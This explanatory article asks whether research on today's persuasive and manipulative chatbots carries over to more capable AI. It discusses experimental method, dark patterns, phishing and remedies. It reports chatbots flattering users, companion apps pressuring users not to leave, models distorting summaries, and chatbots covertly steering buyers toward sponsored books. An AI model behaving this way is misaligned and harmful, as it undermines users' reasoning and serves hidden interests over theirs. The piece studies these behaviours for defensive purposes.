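# Whether research on present-day manipulation carries over to more capable persuasive AI

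## Persuasion, manipulation and the research on them

AI persuasion means changing people's beliefs, wishes or behaviour through communication with an artificial intelligence system. Most of the recent experiments on it use chatbots that run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from huge collections of text. Older research covers website designs that push visitors into purchases and the algorithms that pick what people see on social media. All of this work is on systems that people already use, although much of the worry is about systems that nobody has built. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) warned that highly persuasive AI, once widespread, could alter the information environment enough to contribute to humans losing control of their own future.

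Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, to argue for British policy positions in text conversations with members of the public. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a control group. Chatbots given the same task raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, included results from similar experiments in the safety documents for its model Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the full set of studies, which had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. A safety team can use these results to assess the model it tested. It would also like to know whether a lead of a few points in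 a quarter-hour chat helps to predict, or guard against, what a later and possibly far more persuasive model could do, before it can test that model on people.

### Fair and unfair influence

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, for example through deception, pressure or exploiting weaknesses. Some scholars use "persuasion" only for appeals to reason, while others extend it to force and threats. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as influence that a person could in theory resist. This definition excludes coercion but includes both rational persuasion and manipulation.

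Their definitions apply to what an AI system produces. An output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change a user's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. A manipulative output is also likely to influence the user in these ways, but it does so by misrepresenting information or exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, such as the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. It must also be likely to damage the autonomy, quality or integrity of the person's decision-making. Without this condition, the definition would be too broad, because almost any message engages some mental shortcut. Deception, which means causing false beliefs, is one form of manipulation. Playing on someone's guilt can be another, even when it involves no false statements.

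Rational persuasion and manipulation differ in their process, whatever the result. Someone who gives a parent excellent reasons to serve a child a nutritious meal, unaware that the child is allergic to an ingredient, may cause harm without manipulating anyone. A fitness coach who shames a client into exercising is manipulating the client, but may improve the client's health. The same coach may also cite good medical evidence, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice because so many real conversations mix the two.

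Neither definition requires the system to intend anything. Burtell and Woodside also leave out intent. They give the example of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, although Google did not want to persuade him of this.

Two borderline cases make the distinction between persuasion and manipulation harder to draw. In the first, a chatbot states only true facts but picks them so as to leave a false impression. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports on a chatbot close to this one. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and OpenAI's model GPT-4o argued that it was true. When the model was free to lie, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. In a separate experiment, the researchers told it to use only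 accurate and truthful arguments. Belief still rose by about 4.6 points, although an automated fact-check classed roughly nine in ten of the theories as false. False claims may explain part of that rise, because 5.9% of the model's claims were still false. Selection and emphasis probably explain some of the rest.

El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking as a persuasive mechanism because it draws attention away from facts that may matter more. It best fits their definition of manipulation when the missing facts would have changed the person's conclusion and the person has no reason to suspect anything is missing. Each statement is sound, but together they misrepresent the evidence. A debater who openly argues one side also selects facts, but the audience can allow for it.

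Flattery is hard to classify as manipulation because the people it supposedly harms are content with it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either did or did not take their side. The flattered participants were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, people also trusted the flattering replies more and rated them as better. If manipulation is judged by the process of influence, their enjoyment does not rule it out, and the test is whether they took the praise for a judgement on the facts. There is some evidence that they did, since the effect in a companion experiment was stronger among people who thought their adviser was objective. Agreement interferes with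 users' reasoning when they take it for an independent opinion but the chatbot would have agreed with almost anyone, whereas a compliment they recognise as mere politeness does not.

Both cases are easy to miss when researchers count manipulative tactics. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to check chatbot replies for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. The list omits flattery and selective use of facts, and every participant, even in the control group, received one-sided information by design. More manipulative wording also does not always make a model more persuasive. In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of replies contained at least one tactic when the researchers had told the model to manipulate, against 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal, but the rates at which people changed their minds did not differ significantly between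 the two groups. In the finance and health studies, the instruction to manipulate did raise one measure of belief change each. Measuring how a model behaves is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its effect on people, and vice versa.

### Designers, metrics and trained models

Before chatbots, research on digital influence dealt largely with dark patterns, interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. A human designer does the steering by deciding which boxes are ticked by default and how many screens a customer must go through to cancel a subscription. El-Sayed and colleagues call such designers "choice architects", who can push people towards an option without technically removing the others.

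A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or products a person sees, usually to maximise a measure such as clicks or time spent. Engineers pick the measure and the algorithm finds ways to raise it, so the system could change users' tastes or opinions without anyone having planned it. Burtell and Woodside report a concern that such a system could improve its score by making users more predictable, but they say it was unclear whether this happens in practice.

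Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Cheng and colleagues found it in all 11 models they tested, which on average endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The trained model produces the flattery without a designer writing it. One likely source of the tendency is training on human ratings, since people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. The wording differs in every conversation, which makes sycophancy harder to inspect than a ticked box.

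### How a persuasion experiment works

A participant rates their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns the participant at random either to a treatment group, whose members talk with a persuader, or to a control group. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' final averages:

effect = average final agreement in the treatment group − average final agreement in the control group

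If the treatment group ends on 58 and the control group on 50, the effect is 8 percentage points.

Random assignment lets researchers attribute the difference to the conversation. People who seek out a political chatbot may be more open-minded or more bored than people who avoid one, so comparing the two groups would mix the effects of those traits with the effect of the chatbot. Random assignment spreads such traits evenly across groups, apart from chance differences. Researchers express the uncertainty due to chance as a confidence interval. For the chatbots' 4.6-point lead over the debaters, the 95% interval ran from 3.1 to 6.1. Large samples narrow the interval. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues.

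The meaning of an effect depends on what the control group did. In the experiment with debaters, the control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral subject, so the measured effect excludes any effect of just talking to a machine. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read cards that argued for one side, so the results measure how much more effect the chatbot had than the cards. Costello and colleagues used no such group. They measured how far each person's belief moved and relied on earlier evidence that a chat about something unrelated barely shifts belief.

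Subject matter and format also make a large difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, lists one experiment in which written AI messages on policy issues had an effect of 9 points and another in which AI-written propaganda had an effect of 21.2. Human-written text had similar effects, of 8 and 23 points respectively. Someone comparing only the AI figures might conclude that one model was more than twice as persuasive as the other.

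Averages are also the wrong measure for someone worried about a few people changing their minds drastically, because they don't show how far each person moved. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 13.6 points when it argued for them and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against them, a difference that could be due to chance. But 16% of the people it argued out of a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those it argued into one.

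The agreement scale also stops at 100, so a participant who starts at 85 can rise by only 15 points, however good the persuader. Across the first two experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues in 2026, the chatbots' lead over humans was 8.7 points among people who began with relatively low agreement and 3.7 among those who began with relatively high agreement. The researchers suggest that this limit may be part of the reason. A much stronger persuader would reach it more often, so the measured effect would understate the persuader's strength. Most of these ratings also come minutes after the conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants a month after their 2025 experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

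### How a language model is made

A language model is a network of numbers called weights. During pretraining, the model predicts what comes next in text that developers feed it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining produces a base model that can continue a text but has no settled way of holding a conversation.

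Post-training shapes how the model behaves in conversation. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, they score its outputs and adjust the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The scores may come from human ratings, but people cannot rate every output, so developers often train another model, called a reward model, to score them.

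Hackenburg and colleagues applied these tools to persuasion in 2025. They used 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round of their study for supervised fine-tuning. They also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the other person's belief. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted shift. The researchers did not have to specify which tactics the reward model should favour, or whether those tactics should be honest.

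### What "more capable" can mean

A later model might have more pretraining than today's models, different post-training, more computation for each answer, or tools that let it research a person before writing to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent progress increasingly to post-training and to computation at the time of use. Such changes in how a system is built could greatly improve its mathematics without making it more persuasive.

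Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, measures capability by comparison with people instead, in four tiers that Linch calls crude:

- the median human
- the median professional at their own task, such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating
- the human peak, with Henry Kissinger and Zhou Enlai as the examples for diplomacy
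- genuinely superhuman persuasion

Superhuman persuasion means persuasion clearly better than that of the best humans on several important dimensions. For Linch, these include building relationships, capturing attention, influencing whole populations and inventing ideologies. Beating champion debaters in short text conversations about British policy meets that standard on only one dimension. Linch puts current systems no higher than the second tier overall.

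The tiers have no unit of measurement, and a given number of percentage points does not correspond to any of them. A system can also be in different tiers for different skills. The top tier is the loosest because it has no upper limit. It would include both a system slightly better than the best human negotiators, fundraisers and orators and one that could talk almost anybody into almost anything. Experiments on today's chatbots might be a fair guide to the first system but a very poor guide to the second.

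## What it takes for a finding to carry over to a more capable system

Researchers have argued for years over whether work on current AI has much to do with far more capable AI, usually under the labels "near-term" and "long-term". Baum (2016) quotes Kate Crawford of Microsoft, who called the fear of superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, because he argued that nobody can work productively on a problem so far away. Ng's objection would be much weaker if experiments on today's persuasive AI were informative about later systems.

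### Near-term and long-term

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that the two labels mix up four separate dimensions:

- capabilities: whether research deals with current AI systems or much more advanced ones
- impacts: whether it deals with immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future
- certainty: whether the issues are well understood or speculative
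- extremity: whether it covers effects of any size or gives priority to very large ones

Each dimension is a matter of degree, and a problem can be at the near end of one and the far end of another. For instance, Prunkl and Whittlestone ask how today's data-intensive applications may eventually affect privacy norms. Conversely, a far more capable system that persuaded people to hand over their savings in the week of its release would combine advanced capabilities with an immediate impact.

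Unclear labels have led people to argue about different things without realizing it. AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was coming soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the two sides really disagreed about how important and tractable it is to work on the risk now.

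One objection is that the four dimensions tend to go together. Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that they are not fully independent, since studying the largest impacts may require more speculation. If the dimensions nearly always coincide, the old labels lose little information. A more serious difficulty for persuasion research is that effects may not change smoothly even if capabilities lie on a spectrum. Temperature is also a spectrum, but measurements of water between 20 and 80°C would not show that it boils at a higher temperature.

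In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) call the perceived disconnect between near-term and long-term work a mistake. They argue that people worried about the distant future should care about current work because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could significantly affect long-term outcomes. They also argue that people working on current problems could use the forecasting and contingency planning done by those focused on the long term.

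These are good reasons for the two groups to talk to each other, but they concern how today's choices influence later events. A law about chatbots could still be in force in twenty years even if none of the measurements behind it still held. This persistence could also do harm, for example if companies kept testing persuasion in 15-minute chats long after the danger had moved to year-long relationships. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* describes the underlying problem as a Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's impacts are hard to predict early on and hard to change once they are visible. It recommends studying impacts 5 to 15 years ahead, which helps only to the extent that current trends are a guide over that period.

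People can cooperate even if present findings don't predict what later models will do. *Bridging the gap* proposes an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal term for people agreeing on what to do while differing about why. Someone worried about fraud and someone worried about humans losing control of AI could both support independent persuasion tests for new models. Predicting how a later model will affect people is harder, because a result measured on one system has to hold for another.

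### What might carry over

A persuasion experiment can show how large an effect is, which causes matter most, how the effect works and how to counter it. Any one of these findings can carry over to a more capable system without the others.

The size of an effect is the part of a finding least likely to carry over. The chatbots' lead of 4.6 points over champion debaters depended on the topics, the format and the model, and a more capable model would presumably have a different lead. A forecaster can at best hope that the size changes in a regular way.

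A ranking of causes can carry over even if the sizes of their effects change. Akbulut and colleagues summarise earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues as showing that factual richness mattered more than personalisation or the size of the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that packing in facts adds 3 points to a chatbot's effect today and using personal details adds 1. If a later system gains 9 points from facts and 3 from personal details, the effects have tripled but the ranking has held. If it gains 9 and 12, the ranking has reversed, although both causes still work. A regulator who had neglected personal data because it ranked second would then have overlooked the larger effect.

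The mechanism is how the influence works. People might, for example, give in to a long series of specific claims because they cannot check them on the spot. That could still be true of a later system even if the sizes and the ranking both changed.

Knowing how persuasion works does not guarantee a remedy, and some remedies work without that knowledge. A bank that holds every large transfer for two days gives customers time to reconsider, whether the caller persuaded them with flattery, fear or a tactic nobody has studied. A warning about one tactic does not cover the others. Researchers therefore need to test remedies separately from the causes of persuasion.

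### Four gaps between the study and the target

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes external validity as whether a causal relationship holds across different people, settings, treatments and outcomes. It recommends reading a single study as evidence about one configuration, not about AI in general. For a forecast about more persuasive AI, the important differences are in the system's capability, the setting, the objective and the length of time.

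Capability has the most developed theory, because AI developers face a version of the same problem. They can afford to train a very large model only once, so they experiment on small ones and extrapolate. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, write the effect of a change in training as

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

where ψ is the recipe for training the model, a is the change to it, y is the outcome, ∅ means no change and E is an average over random variation. If the change is extra training in persuasion and the outcome is the persuasive effect, τ is the number of points that the extra training adds. External validity then depends on whether τ for the small model's recipe equals τ for the large one's, or at least predicts it.

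Researchers can sometimes forecast a large model's performance from smaller ones. König and colleagues cite a team that accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion weights from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. Such successes mostly concern how well a model predicts text, and the forecasts often fail when the mix of training data changes. Experiments on small models also cannot show by themselves that the extrapolation is sound, because somebody has to check it at the larger scale. If a behaviour appears only above a certain threshold, nobody can study it in models below that threshold. Persuasion researchers face a harder problem, because the system they want to know about may not exist yet and the outcome they study depends on people as well as on the model.

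Even an existing model's capability is hard to measure. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, a 2026 paper on tests of AI agents, warns that small changes to the prompt, the supporting software or the amount of text a model is allowed to produce can reverse a reported result. A persuasion experiment with a mediocre prompt may therefore understate how persuasive the same model can already be.

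The same model's persuasive effect can vary greatly with the setting. In the nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro had its largest advantage over information cards in finance, a smaller one in public policy and the smallest in health, and results in one domain did not predict results in the others well. Some of this variation may be due to the cards, which were unusually effective in the health study. Results also differed by country, significantly so in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States. In health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action even though their beliefs strengthened less, so a researcher who measured only beliefs would have misjudged how they would act.

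*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that what users type in open-ended conversation may depend on the model's replies and the interface as well as on their own choices, so past conversations cannot establish what future ones will be like. A more persuasive model would probably lead people into conversations they never had with earlier models, so its greater capability would also make the setting less like the one studied.

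The third gap is whose objective the system pursues. In an experiment, researchers choose the goal and ethics rules limit the stakes. Akbulut and colleagues used fictitious supplements and investment funds, and small bonuses that participants could give up. Their results show what a model can do when told to persuade someone. Outside the laboratory, the goal might belong to an advertiser, a fraudster or a company that wants longer conversations, or the model might have acquired it in training. Different goals would lead to different tactics. For example, training for long conversations could favour replies that keep a user unsure, which a study of belief change might record as a failure to persuade. A recommender system could even influence people without having any goal of persuading them.

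Duration covers both how long a person is exposed and how long the effect lasts. The conversations in the Gemini studies could be as short as five exchanges. *Reality Check* (2025), a critique of standard AI tests, notes that some failures may appear only in deployment or over longer periods. A chatbot that someone talks to every day for a year could earn their trust long before asking for anything, or it could become tiresome. One session cannot show which is more likely, even with a follow-up survey a month later.

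### The continuity argument

Anyone who uses present research to anticipate a stronger persuader relies on something like the following premises. The last is necessary only for remedies.

1. Present research has found a mechanism that moves people.
2. People respond to it in the same way whatever produces it.
3. A more capable system will rely mainly on it.
4. The setting that researchers studied resembles the one that matters.
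5. The system will not adapt around the remedy.

If the first four are true, researchers already know the main way the later system would influence people. If the fifth is also true, a remedy that blocks the mechanism now should keep blocking it. But researchers can't infer an effect size from this argument, because a later system could use the same mechanism on the same people in the same setting and be several times as good at it.

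Showing that a chatbot changed people's minds doesn't identify the mechanism, because any part of the conversation could have been responsible. Akbulut and colleagues found that appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief, and maligning other groups with more. But the experiment didn't control when the model used these tactics. The model may have used guilt mostly with people who were already resisting, which could make guilt look less effective than it is. An experiment that assigned the tactics at random would settle this.

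The premise that people respond the same way whatever the source has some support. In experiments listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, comparable human-written and AI-written messages had similar effects. But beliefs about the source can change the response. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery had more effect on people who thought their adviser was objective. If the public came to see AI systems as wiser than any human expert, the same words might persuade people more. Widespread distrust could have the opposite effect.

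The least secure premise is that a more capable system will rely mainly on the mechanism that researchers have already found. This premise has some support, because human psychology changes far more slowly than AI models do, and training will tend to reinforce whatever works on people. If specific facts sway people, a better model may simply find better facts. But experiments can detect only the mechanisms that the tested persuaders can use. For example, a study will not detect the gradual manipulation of someone's friendships over several months if its models cannot do this or have only fifteen minutes. People who argue that stronger persuaders would differ in kind mostly dispute this premise.

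For a finding to carry over, the study's setting has to resemble the setting of concern in objective and duration as well as in topic and country. A match on topic is not enough if the study used a single supervised chat and the danger comes from a companion app.

A system can adapt around a remedy without cunning, and without its developer intending it. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on the outcomes of real conversations, and many users have learned to distrust urgent requests. Replies that sound urgent will fail more often, so training will favour calmer ones, which get past the users' defence. This is less of a threat when the remedy does not depend on how the message is worded.

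### Phishing emails and chess

Phishing is fraud by messages that pretend to come from a trustworthy sender, often to make someone open a link or reveal a password. Spelling mistakes and awkward grammar were long a useful warning sign, but the NCSC, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says that generative AI can already produce convincing lures without them. Training people to spot such mistakes therefore fails against these lures. *Modeling the Training of Human and GPT-4 Social Engineering Attack Recognition* (Malloy, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) notes that training still relies mostly on simplistic emails written by people. In the paper's experiment, users found emails that humans and AI had written together harder to deal with.

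Much else carries over. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI phishing, AI-written emails often combine familiar principles of persuasion such as authority, scarcity and consistency, while human-written ones rely more on authority and scarcity. The recipient still reads the message in the same inbox, and the fraudster still wants a click, a password or a payment. For this step in capability, the premises about mechanism, response and setting look sound. The remedy failed because it depended on a flaw in the attacker's writing.

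*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) shows which warning signs remain. GPT-4o wrote simulated phishing emails to 180 American workers, using increasing amounts of information about each person's job. Participants said they would open the link in 31.9% of the emails written with the least information and 43.0% of those written with the most. When they explained their judgements, 58 of their 62 comments about the channel were negative (for example, that a colleague would have used Microsoft Teams), as were 123 of their 161 comments about the requested action. Participants knew the emails were simulated, so the percentages do not estimate how many would click in a real inbox.

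A request arriving through the wrong channel may stop being a useful warning sign, as bad spelling has. GPT-4o lacked information about how each workplace communicated, but a system with access to a company's messages could get it. Francia and colleagues recommend teaching staff to verify requests through portals or contact details they already know, though they did not test such training. Calling a colleague on a known number should work even if the email is much better written, because the check does not depend on a mistake in the email. It would stop working if the attacker could also take over the phone line or persuade the colleague to vouch for the request.

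A remedy also has to work now for it to matter whether it carries over. Even good advice, if staff do not follow it, will protect them no better against a stronger attacker. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues report an eight-month randomised experiment with more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation. Across ten simulated phishing campaigns, they found that annual awareness courses and training exercises built into the simulations were of limited value.

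Chess shows a more complete failure of transfer. Beginners soon learn to stop the scholar's mate, in which queen and bishop deliver checkmate on the fourth move, and they learn that a weak opponent will eventually give away a piece. Against a strong chess engine, the defence to the scholar's mate still works but hardly matters, and waiting for a blunder is hopeless. The rules, board and aim are unchanged, but the lessons don't transfer because the engine has better ways to win than the attacks the beginner has practised against, and it answers the beginner's defences as they appear. A beginner could not learn this from a long record of wins against weak players.

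A few precautions, such as starting with an extra queen or declining to play, would help against a chess engine too. They limit what the opponent can do and do not depend on its mistakes. The delay on bank transfers and the call to a known number are precautions of this kind.

It is uncertain how closely persuasion resembles chess. A chess player can improve far beyond the level of a good amateur, but in noughts and crosses even a perfect player cannot beat a careful adult. Listeners can also walk away or refuse to change their minds however good the argument is, whereas a chess player who walks away loses the game. If there is little room to become more persuasive than today's best persuaders, defences that work against them may need little change.

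## Dark patterns and the human weaknesses they exploit

Dark patterns are a first test of the continuity argument because researchers measured them on websites and have since studied them in chatbots. Arunesh Mathur and colleagues found dark patterns on 11.1% of the websites they studied, and more often on popular sites, according to The Regulatory Review's *Dark Patterns Cannot Stay in the Dark* (2022).

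### How the designs work

A default is the option that takes effect if the user does nothing, such as a ticked box that adds insurance to a plane ticket. Defaults work because people tend to leave things as they are, and some take the ticked box for a recommendation. Obstruction makes one choice laborious, for example by requiring six screens and a phone call to leave a service that took one click to join. *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability* (Zac, Huang and colleagues, 2025) links obstruction to hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give immediate costs and rewards far more weight than later ones. Someone with this tendency may accept a year of small charges to avoid spending ten minutes cancelling now.

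False urgency exploits people's fear of missing a chance and leaves them less time to compare offers. A countdown may restart whenever the page reloads, or a site may claim that only one item is left when the warehouse is full. Hidden costs appear at the last step, after the customer has chosen seats and typed in an address. Giving up then means wasting that effort, and the next seller may add the same fees.

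Shaming makes the refusal embarrassing to click through its wording, as in "No, I like paying full price". Zac and colleagues attribute this to framing, where people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. A related visual trick makes the button for accepting bright and the one for refusing a pale grey, so that it looks disabled.

People who aren't gullible have these weaknesses too. Zac and colleagues cite a survey of American consumers by Stango and Zinman, in which the median person showed 10 of 17 possible biases.

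### Experiments on websites

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, measured how much such designs change what people do. They falsely told a representative sample of American adults that they now had a subscription to identity theft protection, free for six months and then billed monthly unless they opted out. The control group could simply accept or decline. In the mild version, the accept button included the word "recommended", and refusing took extra steps, including clicking a statement that the person did not want to protect their data. The aggressive version added several screens about identity theft that people had to sit through before they could refuse, and then a confusingly worded final question.

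In the control group, 11.3% accepted the service. The mild design more than doubled this to 25.8%, and the aggressive one raised it to 41.9%. Only the aggressive design left people in a noticeably worse mood, so a company worried about its reputation would have good reason to choose the mild one.

In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested designs separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best. Loaded wording and claims about what other customers were doing worked moderately well, while messages urging people to act immediately did not increase acceptance. False urgency may work better on someone who already wants a hotel room than on someone offered a product they never asked for.

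Participants in these experiments did not have to pay on the spot, and Zac and colleagues suspect that many did not believe they would ever be charged, since the price made little or no difference to their decisions. In their own experiment, 2,252 British participants reviewed the website of an invented investment product and then received an offer to buy it, with a minimum investment of £10. Those who accepted then saw a payment page. With a neutral offer, 48.8% accepted and 7.9% chose an amount to pay. Making the refusal button grey raised these figures to 70.5% and 15.1%. Obstruction raised acceptance to 61.3% and shaming raised it to 55.4%, but neither had a statistically clear effect on payment.

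The payment page cut the grey button's advantage from about 22 percentage points to 7. But it also put off most people in the neutral group, so the button's relative effect was larger for payment than for acceptance. The grey button raised the acceptance rate by less than half and nearly doubled the payment rate. An extra step saves many people from the consequences of an impulsive click, but it does not cancel the influence on those who continue.

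The two studies had different results on who is most at risk. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that less educated people were more susceptible to the mild design, whereas Zac and colleagues found only weak evidence that education, income or age mattered. The results may differ because the American participants had to refuse a service and the British participants had to buy one.

Being on guard is not enough protection either. University of Chicago's *Designed to Deceive* describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 people signed up for a simulated streaming service, some with explicit instructions to protect their privacy. The instructions helped somewhat, but dark patterns still increased data sharing among these participants.

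### From buttons to conversation

Chatbots can reproduce older dark patterns. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) cites work by Krauß and colleagues in which ChatGPT put deceptive elements into web pages without being asked to. Chatbots can also manipulate people in conversation, and *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how often they do.

The researchers wrote prompts meant to provoke six kinds of behaviour and used language models to generate more, for a total of 660. Fourteen models answered each prompt once, and three of those models judged the answers. On average, the judges found the behaviour in 48% of conversations. The most common kind, at 79%, was "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text when the user has asked only for a summary or a rewording. The rate was 77% for user retention, which includes posing as the user's friend, 29% for brand bias,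 or favouring the developer's own products, and 13% for sycophancy.

The researchers designed the prompts to bring out bad behaviour, so these rates don't measure ordinary use. The categories also cover more than dark patterns in the usual sense. A chatbot that helps a user write misinformation may do harm, but it isn't steering that user. A distorted summary may just be a mistake, in which case better models should produce fewer of them.

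The models date from 2024 or earlier, and their scores do not rise or fall steadily with capability. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 61%, against 49% for the more capable GPT-4 and 55% for GPT-4o. Brand bias in the same three models was 31%, 64% and 63%, respectively. A model's developer was a better predictor of its score than its capability, since all four Anthropic models scored between 30% and 36%. Anyone forecasting how manipulative a later model will be would therefore have to consider what its developer rewards as well as how capable it is.

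*DarkBench* covers what chatbots write but not how people react. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied both in companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six popular apps. In each conversation, GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative. In some, the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon, and in some it acted out grabbing the user by the arm. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellbeing service called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

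Flourish is a public benefit corporation and was the only one of the six that did not sell premium extras, so commercial incentives may explain the contrast. But the audit does not show that the other companies wrote or wanted these tactics. On three apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters. Users create the characters on at least one of these apps, Character.ai, so users who enjoy clinginess may have written some of it in.

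De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. After a plain goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When the companion teased that it had one more thing to say before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Pleading kept them for 42 seconds and the grab by the arm for 63. Judging by the questionnaires, the teaser worked because it made people curious, and anger was one reason people answered the manipulative replies. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. The teaser kept people longer partly because they had to stay to hear the promised remark.

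The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had written back. About three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it, including one who told the chatbot to take care of itself. In a follow-up experiment with 1,160 people, the teaser worked about as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one, so it doesn't depend on an established relationship. Appeals to guilt might well depend on one, but neither experiment lasted long enough for a relationship to form.

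### Selling books by chatbot

Companion apps try to keep people talking, while a shopping assistant may have a product to sell. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined what models do when an advertiser's interests conflict with the user's. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which repeated part of the work, most of the original study's 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when gently nudged to.

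*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people follow such recommendations. Participants were 2,012 American e-book readers, who chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a random choice would be sponsored about 20% of the time. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero.

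| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showing sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

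Moving from search to chat made little difference by itself. The share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the models were instructed to persuade, and results did not differ significantly between the five models. The share was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but that difference could be due to chance.

The chatbots nearly always praised the sponsored books, but making the alternatives less appealing seems to have mattered more. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had attached caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. The chatbots rarely made up claims, so much of their influence resembles the borderline case of a chatbot that misleads by selection and emphasis. As in the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the models chose their own tactics, so these links do not prove that the tactics caused people's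 choices.

The participants also had little at stake, because the book was free and the only alternative was a dollar in cash. Salvi and colleagues point out that they chose the sponsored books at random, and that a real advertiser might do better by matching products to each reader's tastes. ProMarket describes another experiment, in which people who took shopping advice from conversational AI tended to spend more without getting better products.

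### The same weaknesses, but new tactics

These experiments support the premise that people respond to a mechanism in the same way whatever produces it. People stayed to hear a chatbot's last remark much as they might stay to hear a friend's, and many were polite to a program that was pestering them. Conversation can also exploit weaknesses that a web page can hardly reach, such as the feeling that one owes an explanation for leaving. People using a more capable system would have the same impatience, curiosity and good manners.

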